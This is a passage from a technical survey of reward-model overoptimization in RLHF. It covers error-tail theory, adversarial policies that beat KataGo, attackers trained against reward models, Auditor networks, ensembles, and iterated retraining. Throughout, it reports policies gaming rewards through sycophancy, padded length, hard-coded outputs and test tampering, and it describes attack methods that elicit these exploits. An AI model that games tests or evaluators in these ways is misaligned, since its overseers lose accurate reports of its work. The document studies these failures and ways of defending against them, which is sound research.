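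Compressing U into a bounded range doesn't change which response best-of-n selects if the order of the responses stays the same. *Whether or Where?* (2026) therefore audits how well the ranking of responses by U agrees with V among the top candidates. Its method gives the same result under any order-preserving change to the scores but requires labeled outcomes.

### Errors that depend on quality

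The theorems about V rising all assume that the error is independent of V. Real reward models probably violate this assumption, as with excessive length. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* says it assumes independence because it aims to study regressional Goodhart, and because others had already formalized cases where pursuing one goal takes resources from another. The paper also says it is more interesting that V can fail to improve even when the error is unrelated to V.

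Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. When V and X are jointly normal with covariance c, they find that for a high threshold m

E[V given U > m] ≈ m · (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c),

provided that V has the larger variance. V therefore still rises without limit, and dependence changes only how fast. They call this benign, because V keeps improving even though its correlation with U among the top candidates shrinks to zero.

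Without the condition on the variances, V can fall as U rises. For example, if Var(V) = 1, Var(X) = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25. But U and V would then be negatively correlated from the start, and any validation test would show that the reward model was useless. When V and X are jointly normal, V either keeps rising or falls from the beginning, which doesn't match the rise and subsequent fall that researchers observe.

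As in an earlier example, normal errors can produce a rise and fall if their spread depends on quality. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies problems with right and wrong answers, so V is 1 or 0. Let the scores of correct answers be normal with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of wrong answers normal with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n at first improves accuracy and eventually lowers it. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

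n* = exp[(μ₁ − μ₀)² / (2(σ₀ − σ₁)²)].

Suppose the means differ by 1 and σ₁ = 1. If σ₀ is 1.5, n* is about 7. If σ₀ is 1.25, n* is about 3,000. Although n* is only an approximate crossover and not the n with the highest accuracy, it depends heavily on the spread of the scores for wrong answers. Developers who measured only the average scores of right and wrong answers would miss this.

Dependence between the error and V can also make V much worse than it was at the start. In a construction by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of V, but its tail is heavier where V is lower. Selecting for high U then drives average V to minus infinity. Tests for bias or unequal variance would miss this problem, because the errors on good and bad responses differ only in how often they are extreme.

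Lighter tails can make such damage worse, as an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi shows. They let V follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and make large errors occur mainly when V is small. If the error X satisfies P(X > x) = 1/x², responses with U above 100 have an average V of about 0.0001. With a lighter tail of 1/x³, the average falls to about 0.000001. In this construction, an error of a given large size occurs at a lower V when the tail is lighter.

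Feedback from users may create this kind of dependence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose users gradually come to like whatever it shows them, and a proxy that underestimated this effect. Among 100,000 candidate algorithms, U and V had a correlation of 0.8. The best algorithm by V scored about 56,500 on V, but the best by U scored 986 on V. They present this as a suggestive example, not as evidence about real recommenders. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi analyze other sources of dependence. They distinguish three causal structures that can make a proxy diverge from its goal when a model learns without accounting for them. One is the familiar structure in which a hidden factor affects both the proxy and the goal.

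### How heavy the tails are in practice

The outcome the theorems predict depends on the tail of the error, which has to be measured. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts sampled from the language model Llama 2 7B-chat.

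The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on Llama's text. An outlier made Starling's scores on random tokens ambiguous, but Kwa and colleagues judged them consistent with a light tail. They give more weight to the results on Llama's text because a real starting policy writes sentences rather than random tokens. But 16,000 samples contain little information about one-in-a-million events, and the difference between a light and a heavy tail may appear only there. A finite set of texts always has a maximum score, so the practical question is whether the scores behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that training can reach.

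Newer work estimates tails for individual prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the Hill estimator, which infers how slowly a tail thins out from the most extreme values in a sample. Its rewards, U, lie between 0 and 1, so it applies the estimator to 1/(1 − U), which grows large as U approaches 1. Including too few of the top values makes the estimate noisy, while including too many makes it reflect ordinary responses instead of the tail. The estimate describes how responses are distributed near the top of the reward scale, but it does not measure whether they deserve their scores.

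That limitation applies to any measurement of U alone. Kwa and colleagues treat a light-tailed U as strong evidence of a light-tailed X. They mention an exception they consider unusual, in which X and V are both heavy-tailed but largely cancel out. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that this exception may be common, but acknowledge that they are speculating. If some responses are disastrously bad and the reward model gives them unremarkable scores, then V has a heavy lower tail, and X = U − V has a heavy upper tail of nearly the same shape. The dangerous response D in the earlier four-response example is one such response.

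Ordinary optimization almost never selected D, but errors like it remove Theorem 2's protection. If V has a heavy lower tail, a policy can stay very close to the starting policy and still have a far lower average V, for example because training on something else has made disasters slightly more frequent. Tests limited to high rewards will not detect this problem.

### A search for high-scoring tokens

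Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for sequences that Starling scores highly. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of a method developed to find text that bypasses language models' safety training. It uses the network's gradients to choose promising token replacements. They ran it for 1,000 iterations on sequences of 133 tokens.

The best sequence scored 2.24. Llama 2 would produce it with a probability of about e^(−1,340), or one in 10^582. That is about one in 24,000 per token, not much higher than the one in 32,000 chance of picking each token at random from Llama's vocabulary.

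Suppose a policy outputs this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. The KL divergence is about 0.01 × (1,339.7 + log 0.01) = 13.35 nats. Best-of-n reaches the same KL with n near 1.7 million, which would raise a normally distributed U by about five standard deviations. The policy with the strange sequence barely raises the average score. The published paper and the earlier preprint both calculate the gain as 1% of 2.2377 − 0.3329 and give the result as 0.0257, but it should be 0.0190. The printed result would be correct if Llama's average score were −0.3329, so the calculation is probably missing a minus sign.

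This was a worst-case search in the sense used earlier, except that it maximized U and not the error directly. It found an input that an ordinary policy would almost never produce. Under the formula for the KL-penalized optimum, the sequence's higher score would make up for its rarity only if τ were below about 0.002, and at that point many likelier responses would have gained far more. A developer who relied on this sequence would greatly overestimate the danger of ordinary training.

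However, the search ran for only eight hours on one reward model, and a better method might find much higher scores. Starling and the Pythia model are also small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for other sources of reward. Kwa and colleagues expect heavy tails to be more likely when rewards come from real-world outcomes, such as financial returns.

The calculation also assumes that the policy repeats one exact sequence. But a policy could learn a pattern that many sequences share, as in the test with "the". If a family of high-scoring sequences had a combined starting probability of e^(−100), producing sequences from that family 1% of the time would add about 1 nat of KL divergence instead of 13. The low probability of one string is therefore weak evidence that a policy can't exploit the flaw behind it, particularly if the policy learns from the flaws it has already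 found.

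## Policies trained to find a network's flaws

The gradient-guided token search found one string that an ordinary policy would almost never write. An attacker trained with rewards for another network's mistakes instead learns a strategy it can reuse in many situations. The best-studied examples come from the board game Go.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search improves on these suggestions by looking ahead. KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player without search, and is much stronger than any human with 4,096 search steps per move.

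The attacker repeatedly plays a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. It has no access to the copy's weights, but it can query the network, which it uses to predict KataGo's replies when it looks ahead. The attacker starts from random weights and first faces early, weak versions of KataGo, then later versions, then versions with more search.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a hard-coded rule against such passes, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

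A second attacker, trained against the patched program with 14% of KataGo's training compute, lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. When KataGo used 10 million steps, which take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

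Both attackers lose to human amateurs. Yet the second attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never played. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The attack is therefore a general strategy that exploits a weakness other programs share.

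### What the defended versions achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 search steps. But after further training that used about half as much compute as its original training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 steps.

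Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. Another alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which might not have the same weakness. New or retrained attackers beat all three defenses.

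| Defense | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

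In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. Nearly all the other attacks were variants of the ring. Human players see little difference between these variants and handle them all easily, but KataGo's defense against one did not reliably work against the next.

The alternating defense had some effect. Each new version of KataGo soon beat the attacker it had trained against in over 95% of games at 256 steps. The separately trained attacker, which used less than 5% of the defended program's compute, won only 4% of games once KataGo had 4,096 steps. But the final attacker in the series, which used 26% of the defended program's compute, often won even against deep search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack is easy, but that attackers that can adapt have the advantage. This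 fits the earlier inference that fresh labels leave a reward model open to new attacks.

### How the Go attacks differ from RLHF

The Go attacker is rewarded according to the true outcome of the game. Suppose U is KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning after a move, and V is its real chance. The attacker gains when KataGo chooses a move with a high U and a low V, and the result of the game shows whether this has happened. An RLHF policy is rewarded only on U, which in its case is the reward model's score, so its training doesn't specifically reward finding errors.

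The Go attacker also has no KL penalty and no competent starting policy to stay close to. Wang and colleagues trained it from random weights partly to encourage it to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a stronger player. A language model, by contrast, can already write good answers when RLHF begins.

The attacker's situation still resembled that of an RLHF policy. The attacker was rewarded for winning, and it could in principle have won by playing better Go than KataGo, but exploiting a blind spot was much easier. An RLHF policy can likewise raise U by raising either V or X. Playing better Go was very hard because KataGo was already far beyond human level, while early in RLHF there are often easy ways to improve V. The Go results show that a network can be very strong on average and still have simple, severe flaws, which is a reason to doubt that larger reward models will be safe against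 deliberate attack. They are much weaker evidence of how soon an ordinary policy would reach such a flaw.

### An attacker for reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained attackers against reward models, using a method they call Adv-RM. Since V is unknown, they use a second reward model as a rough substitute for it. Let U₁ be the target model's score and U₂ the second model's, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a response's U₁ is above the starting policy's average for that prompt, the attacker's reward is

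U₁ − λU₂,

with λ between 8 and 12. Any other response earns less than this. The attacker therefore looks for responses that the target rates above average and the second model rates as terrible.

Both parts of the rule contribute to the attacker's success. With equal weights on the two models, the attacker can satisfy the rule with responses that both models rate highly, though to different degrees, and its success rate fell from 93% to 16%. Without the threshold on U₁, the rate fell to zero.

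These rates come from a test modelled on the 2022 experiment, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for V and 8-billion-parameter models as targets. An attack succeeded if the target scored the response above average while V was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on 93% of training prompts and 100% of new ones. For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues trained an ordinary policy for three times as long as it took V to peak. Its responses met the same standard on 3% of training prompts and 1% of new ones.

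They also attacked three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Here an attack succeeded if human annotators preferred the response that the target had scored lower. Success rates were 100%, 83% and 79%, compared with 18% to 24% for ordinary overoptimized policies. The smallest model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to text without punctuation. The models differ in much besides size, so the small decline in success rates is weak evidence that larger reward models are harder to attack.

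Attacks on one of these models rarely worked on another. But subtracting λU₂ steers the attacker away from any flaw that the second model shares, so this result does not show that reward models have few flaws in common. Another result suggests that shared blind spots exist. When Llama 405B, a large language model, replaced the human judges, it recognized only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model as successful, while the humans recognized 83%.

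To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues pair each successful attack with an above-average response from the starting policy, which they label as preferred. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained on real preference data with the repaired reward model kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF. In the simulated test, the highest V reached during training was only slightly better than before. The whole procedure used about three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF.

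### Does ordinary training find the same flaws?

Deliberate attacks and ordinary training seem to exploit largely different flaws, so attacking a reward model may not show developers how it will fail in use. Ordinary policies had a success rate of 1% to 3%, and they mostly wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting, while the attackers wrote nonsense. But repairing the flaws the attackers found did delay overoptimization, so the two sets of flaws probably overlap.

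The earlier four-response example shows how both results are possible. Response C is padded and overrated, and response D is dangerous and far rarer. Suppose that the second reward model scores every response correctly and that λ is 10. Ignoring the rescaling, the attacker's reward is 5 + 30 = 35 for C and 1 + 200 = 201 for D, so a perfect attacker would choose D. Retraining on D would leave C overrated, and ordinary training would still fail. But the starting policy produces C 100,000 times as often as D, so a real attacker would probably find C first. Retraining on C would correct the error that makes ordinary training fail, so a limited attacker could be more useful here than a perfect one.

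Another possible explanation for the delay is that retraining teaches the reward model that text unlike the starting policy's is usually bad, which would work like a KL penalty built into the reward. Bukharin and colleagues' comparison with RRM, the robustness method mentioned earlier, partly supports this. RRM adds responses taken from other prompts, without searching for flaws, and in their tests such responses never fooled the target. Yet retraining on them also made policy training considerably more stable. Adv-RM did better still, so finding actual flaws probably accounts for some of the delay, but not all of it.

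The flaws that a deliberate attack finds therefore seem to overlap only partly with those that an ordinary policy exploits. A reward model may support plenty of useful training even if it fails an attack, and withstanding one doesn't rule out flaws that an ordinary policy will exploit.

### An auditor trained against an attacker

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, use an attacker that is closer to an ordinary policy. Their "Hacker" receives U as part of its reward and has a KL penalty, but it also has to evade an "Auditor". This is a small network that reads the reward model's last hidden layer and estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker maximizes

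U + 0.5 log A − (KL penalty),

so it loses reward when the Auditor suspects it. The two train in alternation, and the Auditor also practises on old Hacker responses that it found difficult.

The Auditor needs examples of both genuine and suspicious responses. The genuine ones are human-preferred responses that also pass task-specific checks. The suspicious ones are Hacker responses that outscore the human-preferred response but differ from the rejected one in an unusual way. Beigi and colleagues measure this difference by comparing two directions in the hidden layer, one from the rejected response to the preferred one and the other from the rejected response to the Hacker's.

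Finally, they freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy with U · A^γ as its reward, where γ is 2 or 3. With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.9 keeps 81% of its score, and one with A = 0.2 keeps 4%. This works only for positive scores, since shrinking a negative score towards zero would reward the suspicious response.

#### Comparison with Adv-RM

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The sycophancy rate measures how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Code gaming is the share of solutions that GPT-4 classified as hard-coding expected outputs or tampering with tests.

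| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward-model ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
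| Reward model retrained on Hacker responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to its reliance on disagreement between reward models. If both models learned from the same data to favor agreeable answers, they won't disagree about sycophantic ones, so the attacker earns no reward for sycophancy and the repair will miss it. Retraining on the Hacker's responses reduced all three kinds of exploitation more than Adv-RM did. This fits the idea that an attacker resembling an ordinary policy finds more of the flaws that matter in ordinary training.

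The Auditor did better again, more likely because it receives additional information than because it checks responses continuously. Beigi and colleagues favor the second explanation and argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. But the Auditor is also frozen during policy training, and a reward model also scores every response. Among responses that the reward model scored above 0.85, genuine ones averaged 0.91 and exploits 0.89, while the Auditor gave them average probabilities of 0.89 and 0.21. Part of the gap in the Auditor's probabilities may reflect authorship, since the genuine examples came from the dataset and not from a trained policy. However, an Auditor that recognized only authorship would also have penalized good new answers, and the policy trained with the actual Auditor became almost as helpful as under plain PPO.

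Freezing the Auditor also relies on the assumption that an ordinary policy is a milder opponent than the Hacker. This is plausible for policies that do not try to evade detection, but the Go results show that a defense may not hold once an opponent has time to adapt to it.

Exploits also spread between tasks. A Hacker trained only on code gaming became more sycophantic (its rate rose from 36% to 59%), and one trained only on sycophancy gamed code 28% of the time instead of 4%. Auditors trained on sycophancy could recognize length exploits fairly well, and vice versa, but transfer to or from code was little better than chance. Training on one exploit can therefore produce another that an Auditor trained on the first would largely miss.

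#### Three ways for U and V to diverge

Beigi and colleagues tracked U and true task performance during ordinary RLHF in each setting. With sycophancy, the two rose together for much of training and diverged late. With answer length, true performance peaked early and then declined while U kept rising, much as in the 2022 experiment. With code, the two diverged earliest, and did so abruptly. Once the policy learned to exploit the tests, U rose much faster and true performance fell below the starting policy's.

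The difference between the last two may come from how widely one exploit applies. Answers can grow longer gradually, and the useful length varies between questions, so performance drops at different times on different questions and the average falls smoothly. But a trick for passing visible tests may work on most coding tasks, so performance would drop on all of them together. Whether the drop is abrupt or smooth therefore doesn't establish whether the policy has its own goal. The trend in V may give developers warning of excessive length but very little warning of code gaming.

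Each task measures true performance differently, so the curves are hard to compare precisely. The collapse in the code curve is also hard to reconcile with the table, where the PPO policy passes more held-out tests than the starting policy. The collapse must be in another measure of performance or at another point in training.

### Ensembles as a diagnostic

A cheaper way to learn about a reward model's errors is to train several reward models and average their scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out which errors this removes. Write model j's score as

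U_j = V + b_j + X_j,

where b_j is a constant for each prompt and so does not affect which response wins. Suppose there are J models whose errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the averaged error is

σ² [1/J + (1 − 1/J)ρ].

If the models have the same constant, the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores around the average, is

σ² (1 − 1/J)(1 − ρ).

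The two quantities add up to σ². Averaging an ensemble cancels the part of the error that is visible as disagreement among its members and leaves the rest, which their disagreement doesn't reveal.

Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the error variance to 0.2σ². If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6σ², and no number of such models would reduce it below 0.5σ². For normally distributed errors, Afrin and Shihab show that best-of-n overestimates V by at most √(2v log n) on average, apart from the constant, where v is the variance of the averaged error. With n = 1,000 and σ = 1, this bound is 3.7 for one model, 1.7 for five independent models and 2.9 for five with a correlation of 0.5. More models with the same correlation could not lower it below 2.6.

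The bound also covers an adaptive search, provided the errors stay as well behaved throughout. That condition is doubtful for a policy moving into unfamiliar text.

#### Why shared errors are invisible

Suppose every model in an ensemble overrates long answers by one point. Their scores would be the same if long answers really were one point better and the models were right. More generally, adding any amount to V and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Analyzing the scores alone therefore cannot reveal a shared error, and agreement between the models is no evidence against one.

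Detecting a shared flaw requires outside evidence about V. If researchers use one stronger judge as a stand-in for V, that judge's noise appears in every model's estimated error and looks exactly like a shared flaw. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two stand-ins whose errors are independent of each other and of the models'. Multiplying the errors measured against one by those measured against the other then cancels the stand-ins' noise on average. They recommend stand-ins that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge, because two similar language models could make the same mistakes.

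#### What ensembles removed in practice

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal found that ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained from different random starting points than when only the fine-tuning differed. But even separately pretrained models made similar errors, which policies continued to exploit.

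*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same limit with language models as the evaluators. Training against a group of evaluators gave a smoother reward curve than training against one. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved at first but fell with extended training, while the group's reward kept rising.

In the Llama results above, the ensemble removed about 53% of PPO's increase in sycophancy, 61% of its increase in length and 31% of its increase in code gaming. A KL penalty alone removed 41%, 40% and 25% of these increases, respectively. If the remaining exploitation comes from errors that the reward models share, those errors account for much of the problem, especially in code.

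An ensemble can help diagnose a fall in V. If averaging makes the fall disappear, the errors were probably specific to individual models, and more models should help. If V still falls, the models probably share the error, and the developers need different data or better labels. Neither result shows whether the cause is regressional or extremal Goodhart. Annotators' mistakes can put the same noise into every model, and models trained on similar data can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

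In Adv-RM's simulated test, disagreement on individual responses correlated with V at only −0.05 among the starting policy's responses, but at −0.70 among the attacker's. Disagreement is therefore useful for detecting bizarre text, but penalizing it during ordinary training may mostly add noise.

### Preparing for the worst possible reward

Instead of looking for flaws, developers can choose a policy that would do reasonably well whatever the flaws turn out to be. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that U and V have a known correlation r under the starting policy. Rescale both to have mean 0 and variance 1 there, and let g be the new policy's average U. Then its average V is at least

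r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

The policy maximizes this lower bound. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over the starting policy's responses. If g = 1 and r = 0.4, the smallest possible χ² is 1, which gives a bound of 0.4. When χ² = 2, the bound falls to −0.52. The policy may therefore raise U only in ways that involve little unnecessary change.

Chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than KL to rare responses that become common. The policy in the previous section that made enormous errors with a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats would have a χ² of about 100.

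Liu and colleagues tested the method on RLHF, a small gridworld, and simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. Its worst-case results beat those of an earlier method with a simpler χ² penalty, while V remained competitive. They acknowledge that a policy can become too cautious if the set of possible rewards is too broad. To address this, they propose considering only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, but this version's advantage shrank when V depended on features it left out.

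In the four-response example, for any assumed correlation up to 0.99, the best policy by this rule gives the good response B about 99.75% of the time and the padded response C about 0.25%. Its average V is 1.99, compared with a peak of 1.12 for the KL-penalized policy. If C were really a superb answer with V = 5, U would have no flaw, but a policy trained on the same cautious assumption would still give C only 0.25% of the time. Average V would then be 2.01 instead of nearly 5.

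## Updating the reward model during training

Developers can update a reward model during policy training by pausing at intervals, asking people to compare the current policy's answers, and retraining the reward model on the new comparisons. Researchers call this iterated RLHF when there are a few large rounds and online RLHF when the updates are frequent. It resembles retraining on an attacker's examples, except that the examples come from ordinary training. In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether paying for enough new labels would solve the problem of a reward model's vulnerability.

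### The exchange over vulnerable reward models

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organization FAR AI, argues that most plans for aligning a powerful system use a "helper" network to train or check it, and that these plans fail if the system can exploit the helper. The essay puts RLHF among the riskiest plans because training rewards the policy for exploiting its helper, the reward model.

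The essay argues that more capable networks probably won't be robust by default. For example, a leading defense for image classifiers could guarantee correct answers on only 54.6% of test images when an attacker made changes too small for people to see, while an undefended network from 2012 classified 62% of unaltered images correctly. The essay also says that fresh human labels help, but that the policy may find exploits faster than people can correct them, or may learn to fool the people too.

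In the online discussion, a critic replied that RLHF only needs a reward model that is mostly right, on average, about the answers the policy currently gives, not a robust one. Any fixed reward model will fail under enough optimization, but each new batch of labels allows a little more optimization before that happens. If the policy exploits a flaw, the bad answers appear in the next batch and people mark them down. A less robust reward model therefore needs more labels, and the critic believed that larger models needed fewer.

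Adam Gleave of FAR AI, who also worked on the Go attacks, answered that the number of labels could matter enormously. The number needed might grow linearly with task difficulty if the reward model generalizes well from corrections, but exponentially if people have to correct most flaws one at a time. He also expected future training to need more labels. RLHF mostly brings out abilities that a pretrained model already has, but teaching a model to do much better than people would take far more reinforcement learning, and he doubted that labeling could keep pace.

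### Concessions and remaining disagreements

In a later exchange, Gleave agreed that for ordinary RLHF with repeated retraining, the problem is mostly sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from each label. He thought that at worst the policy would keep jumping from one exploit to another, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. He expected the method to work in practice with enough labels and some tuning.

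The critic conceded that the policy's answers must not fool people, and regarded this as a separate problem. The critic also agreed that the KL penalty is probably important, and that long training without fresh labels would be almost hopeless unless something else strongly restrained the policy.

After these concessions, the cost of labels remains a central question. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* similarly argues that much of the earlier alignment work is necessary only if RLHF needs prohibitively many labels.

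They also disagreed about whether rewarding bad behavior, even briefly, could do lasting damage. Gleave worried that it could create a part of the network that works against the developers, and that later corrections might teach that part to hide. The critic doubted that occasional training on exploits would much affect how a policy generalizes. Gleave at first called this lasting harm his main concern, but later said it was not central to his view.

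Gleave suggested that after collecting labels on a policy's answers, developers could return the policy to its last checkpoint and retrain it with the corrected reward model. They would move on only once people approved of the results. The final policy would then never have received a reward for the exploit. He expected this to need more labels but to be safer. The critic did not see an important safety benefit.

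Later evidence supports Gleave on a smaller point. The critic suggested that DPO would resolve the robustness concern because it trains no separate reward model. Gleave guessed that the problem would move into the implicit reward and proposed measuring it using the 2022 study's method. Rafailov and colleagues later did so and found overoptimization.

### Which flaws fresh labels can repair

The four-response example shows why it helps to label the current policy's answers. In 1,000 answers from the starting policy, the padded response C would appear 0.1 times on average. By the time V peaks under KL-penalized training, C makes up 5.9% of answers, so it would appear about 59 times in 1,000 new ones. Labeling answers at that point would provide data on a response the reward model misjudges, before further training lowers V.

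But C might stand for many different overrated answers. Suppose it covers 100 unrelated kinds of padding, all equally common, and one label corrects one kind. The 1,000 new answers would then include about 45 of these kinds, and a few more rounds would correct most of the rest. Suppose instead that the overrated answers combine 20 features of style, each present or absent, for about a million combinations. If the reward model has to learn about each combination separately, the 59 labels correct at most 59 of them, and the next round will go almost the same way as the first. If it learns what each feature contributes, the same 59 labels may be enough to correct all the combinations.

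Gleave's worry about exponential growth is plausible for the first kind of reward model but not for the second. Even with the first, the critic's argument requires only that the policy improve between corrections by more than it loses to new exploits, not that all million combinations be corrected.

### A formula for repeated retraining

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to estimate the benefit of retraining. Suppose developers divide a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. A round covers a distance of d/k, so it raises V by (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

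V = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Compared with a single round over the same distance, k rounds therefore add βd log k to V. Two rounds add 0.69βd and four add 1.39βd. Each further round adds less, with the third contributing 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. In a single round V would peak at βd, and four rounds over the same distance would raise it to 2.39βd.

The α term does not change. Gao and colleagues associate α with the regressional part of the shortfall, so they conclude that retraining has no effect on that part. Their conclusion is only as well supported as that association. The division between α and β also depends on the unit of KL, although the added term βd log k does not.

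The derivation assumes that distances measured in √KL add up across rounds and that α and β stay the same. The second assumption is strong. It implies that if every round continued to its own peak, k rounds would raise V by k times as much as one, so the tenth reward model would bring as much improvement as the first. The formula also overstates the benefit of very short rounds, because its slope is infinite at the start of each round. Gao and colleagues expect the result to fail beyond some number of rounds, but they did not determine that number or test the assumptions.

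A constant β also means that each new reward model is as easy to exploit as the last. V still rises because the developers replace each model before the policy exploits it too far. The formula is thus a mathematical version of the critic's argument that repeated retraining can work without ever producing a robust reward model. Gleave's objection would apply if β rose from round to round, or if each round needed many more labels than the one before.

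### Four rounds with a simulated human

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated retraining with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model that defined V. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model, and optimized the policy with 6,000 steps of PPO and a weak KL penalty.

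In the first round, V collapsed to negative values beyond a KL of about 200 nats. When the researchers returned the policy to its starting point before each round, V stayed positive at that distance by the fourth round with every method of combining the comparisons. The gap between U and V narrowed, and the best V attainable at a given KL rose with each round. The gains shrank and began to level off after the third round. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round with every method.

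The leveling off resembles the diminishing returns in the formula. But the formula divides one training run into short stages, whereas here the whole run was repeated with a better reward model.

Wolf and colleagues tested different datasets, which helps separate the effect of fresh labels from that of more labels. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. But training only on the newest comparisons, without increasing the amount of data, still prevented the collapse. This is expected from the critic's argument, since the newest comparisons cover answers from a recently optimized policy. A mix of old and new comparisons, also fixed in size, did slightly better than the newest alone, so keeping all the comparisons probably helped mainly by providing more data.

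The size of the improvement may not carry over to other settings, because the first reward model may have been unusually easy to exploit. It was trained on only 1,000 comparisons, and reward models in the 2022 experiment did little better than chance with fewer than 2,000.

The results also give Gleave's precaution some support. Policies that continued from the previous round did worse than policies that started again. The continuing policies overoptimized in the second round, and their average V stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which means that the policy's answers had become too uniform for further training to improve them. Starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final policies led to steady improvement, but it did not rescue the most overoptimized runs. The results show no sign of the hidden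 opposition that Gleave feared, but they do show that correcting the reward model doesn't necessarily correct the policy.

This failure does not refute the formula, because the formula's benefit comes from stopping each round early, and these policies were trained well past their peak before receiving a new reward model.

Another measurement suggests that each new reward model had flaws of its own. After rescaling U and V, Wolf and colleagues compared their full distributions, because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the distributions moved apart again once the policy had gone far enough, fastest in the first round.

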